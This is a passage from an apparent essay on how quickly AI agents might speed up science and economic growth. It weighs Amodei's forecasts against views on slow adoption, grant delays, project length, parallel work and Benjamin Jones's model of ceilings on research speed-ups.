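Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is mostly historical. Their figures on AI are from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People use it much more now, so these figures mainly illustrate that people can have access to a tool without relying on it.

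In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described a middle position, in which companies adopt AI faster than any earlier technology but not instantly. Anthropic's annual revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Large companies still adopt its coding tool many months after startups, because lawyers, security staff and several levels of managers have to approve it. But many of these companies are taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process because they find the tool so productive.

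This is good evidence that institutions can move quickly, but it covers only the purchase. A company may buy a tool in a week and then need years to reorganize around it. The revenue is also only about 0.02% of the more than $50 trillion that Patel says the world pays in wages each year.

Patel doubts that adoption is the problem. An AI system can read a company's entire internal chat in minutes, and the company can copy one that already works well. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it all the time. He argues that if AI could really do the job, companies would adopt it at least as readily as they hire people. If he is right, slow adoption may partly reflect what the models still can't do, and it could end suddenly when they improve.

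Blekhman expects science to adapt slowly. He cites a survey in which about 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity over three years, and points out that the gains from computers in the late 1990s came only after companies had reorganized. In biomedical research, getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months even when the application succeeds. Suppose a project waits 15 months for money and the research then takes 24 months. Doing the research twice as fast would cut the total from 39 months to 27, and deciding on the grant in one month would cut it to 25. Doing both would cut it to 13 months, a third of the original time.

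Funders could remove most of the 15-month wait for a grant if they wanted to, because a committee doesn't have to wait for an experiment to run before it reads a proposal. Whether they do probably depends on whether anyone gets blamed for the delay. Governments paid to run stages of COVID-19 vaccine development in parallel when everyone could see the harm a slow vaccine would do, but few people notice when a grant committee delays a discovery by a year. Even when an institution speeds up its own part, the whole process may not get faster, as happened with the US grid operators' connection studies.

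### Can more projects make up for slow ones?

Amodei's argument relies heavily on running many projects at once. How much this helps within a decade depends on how long each project takes. Suppose a field has always started and finished one project a year, and agents now let it start ten a year without shortening any of them.

| Length of each project | Projects finished in the next ten years | Longest chain of new projects in that time |
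|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 91 | 10 |
| 5 years | 55 | 2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1 |

Without agents, the field would finish ten projects in the decade, however long each one takes. With agents, if projects take one year, it produces nearly a century's worth of output in that decade. If they take ten years, agents add nothing until the decade is over, when the number of projects finished per year jumps tenfold.

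Amodei's forecast therefore depends on short projects as well as clever researchers. He estimates that a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, and that a few tries would be enough. Clinical development currently takes about ten years. If it still took that long, most of the new treatments would arrive after his deadline, no matter how many companies started at once.

The last column matters when discoveries build on one another. A century has room for 20 five-year projects in a row. To fit the same chain into a decade, each project would have to take six months, and running more projects in parallel would not change that. Amodei thinks most major discoveries are independent, but this is his impression as a biologist, not a measurement. The CRISPR example suggests that discoveries that look independent may have needed the same earlier data.

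Economic growth depends on both the number of projects and their length. If each generation of technology makes the economy *m* times as productive and takes *L* years, the growth rate is

ln(*m*) / *L*

If each generation takes five years and brings a 20% gain, growth is about 3.6% per year. Halving the time per generation would double that rate, and so would raising the gain per generation to 44%. Running more projects side by side is one way to find larger gains. But ten times as many projects rarely produce ten times the gain, because some duplicate each other and the best ideas were probably already among the original projects.

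### Which fields speed up first?

A model by another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows why the answer differs so much between fields. Research consists of necessary tasks, some of which machines already do. If AI takes over more of them and machines become infinitely good at everything they do, progress speeds up by at most

1 / ((1 − *s*) · ρ)²

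Here *s* is the share of research spending that already goes to machines, about a third, and ρ is the share of people's current tasks that still need people. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in Amdahl's law. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of fields with a median close to 0.5, though they come from differences between researchers, not between machines.

The square appears because a laboratory can move the money it saves to the tasks that remain. If the remaining task is interviewing patients, for example, the laboratory can hire more interviewers. But more money doesn't help if the remaining task is waiting for mice to age, so the square doesn't apply and the ceilings are much lower.

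| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if money can speed up the rest | Ceiling if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 75% | 36 | 6 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

Even these ceilings are too high, because they assume that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. If AI can perform half of the tasks that machines do today, infinite intelligence at those tasks alone would speed up research by only 44%. One task in economics has already become much faster. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix, which would take him a lifetime by hand. He points out that economists still don't understand the economy a million times better, because people have to decide which matrix to invert.

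Mathematics and software should speed up first, because agents can do most of the work and a computer can test much of it within seconds. AI research should follow soon after, although its larger experiments need scarce chips. Fields where robots can run experiments in hours or days, such as enzyme design and some chemistry, should come next. Drug development and particle physics should speed up much later, because drug developers have to wait for patients and physicists have to wait for new accelerators. Within each field, theory and the analysis of existing data will probably speed up before work that needs new measurements.

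The time from a question to an answer that other researchers rely on would be a better measure of a field's speed than the number of papers, which is not reliable. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that scientists can produce more without making more progress, and they question the common view that AI will greatly speed up science.

A laboratory or company that plans around agents needs to forecast separately how much work it will finish and when each project will end. Suppose a manufacturer spends nine months developing a product and then waits three months for a safety certificate. If agents develop the product ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9. If they also let the manufacturer develop ten products side by side, and the certifier can keep up, the manufacturer can launch about 31 products a year instead of one. But it can still only use customer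 feedback on one generation to design the next about three times a year.
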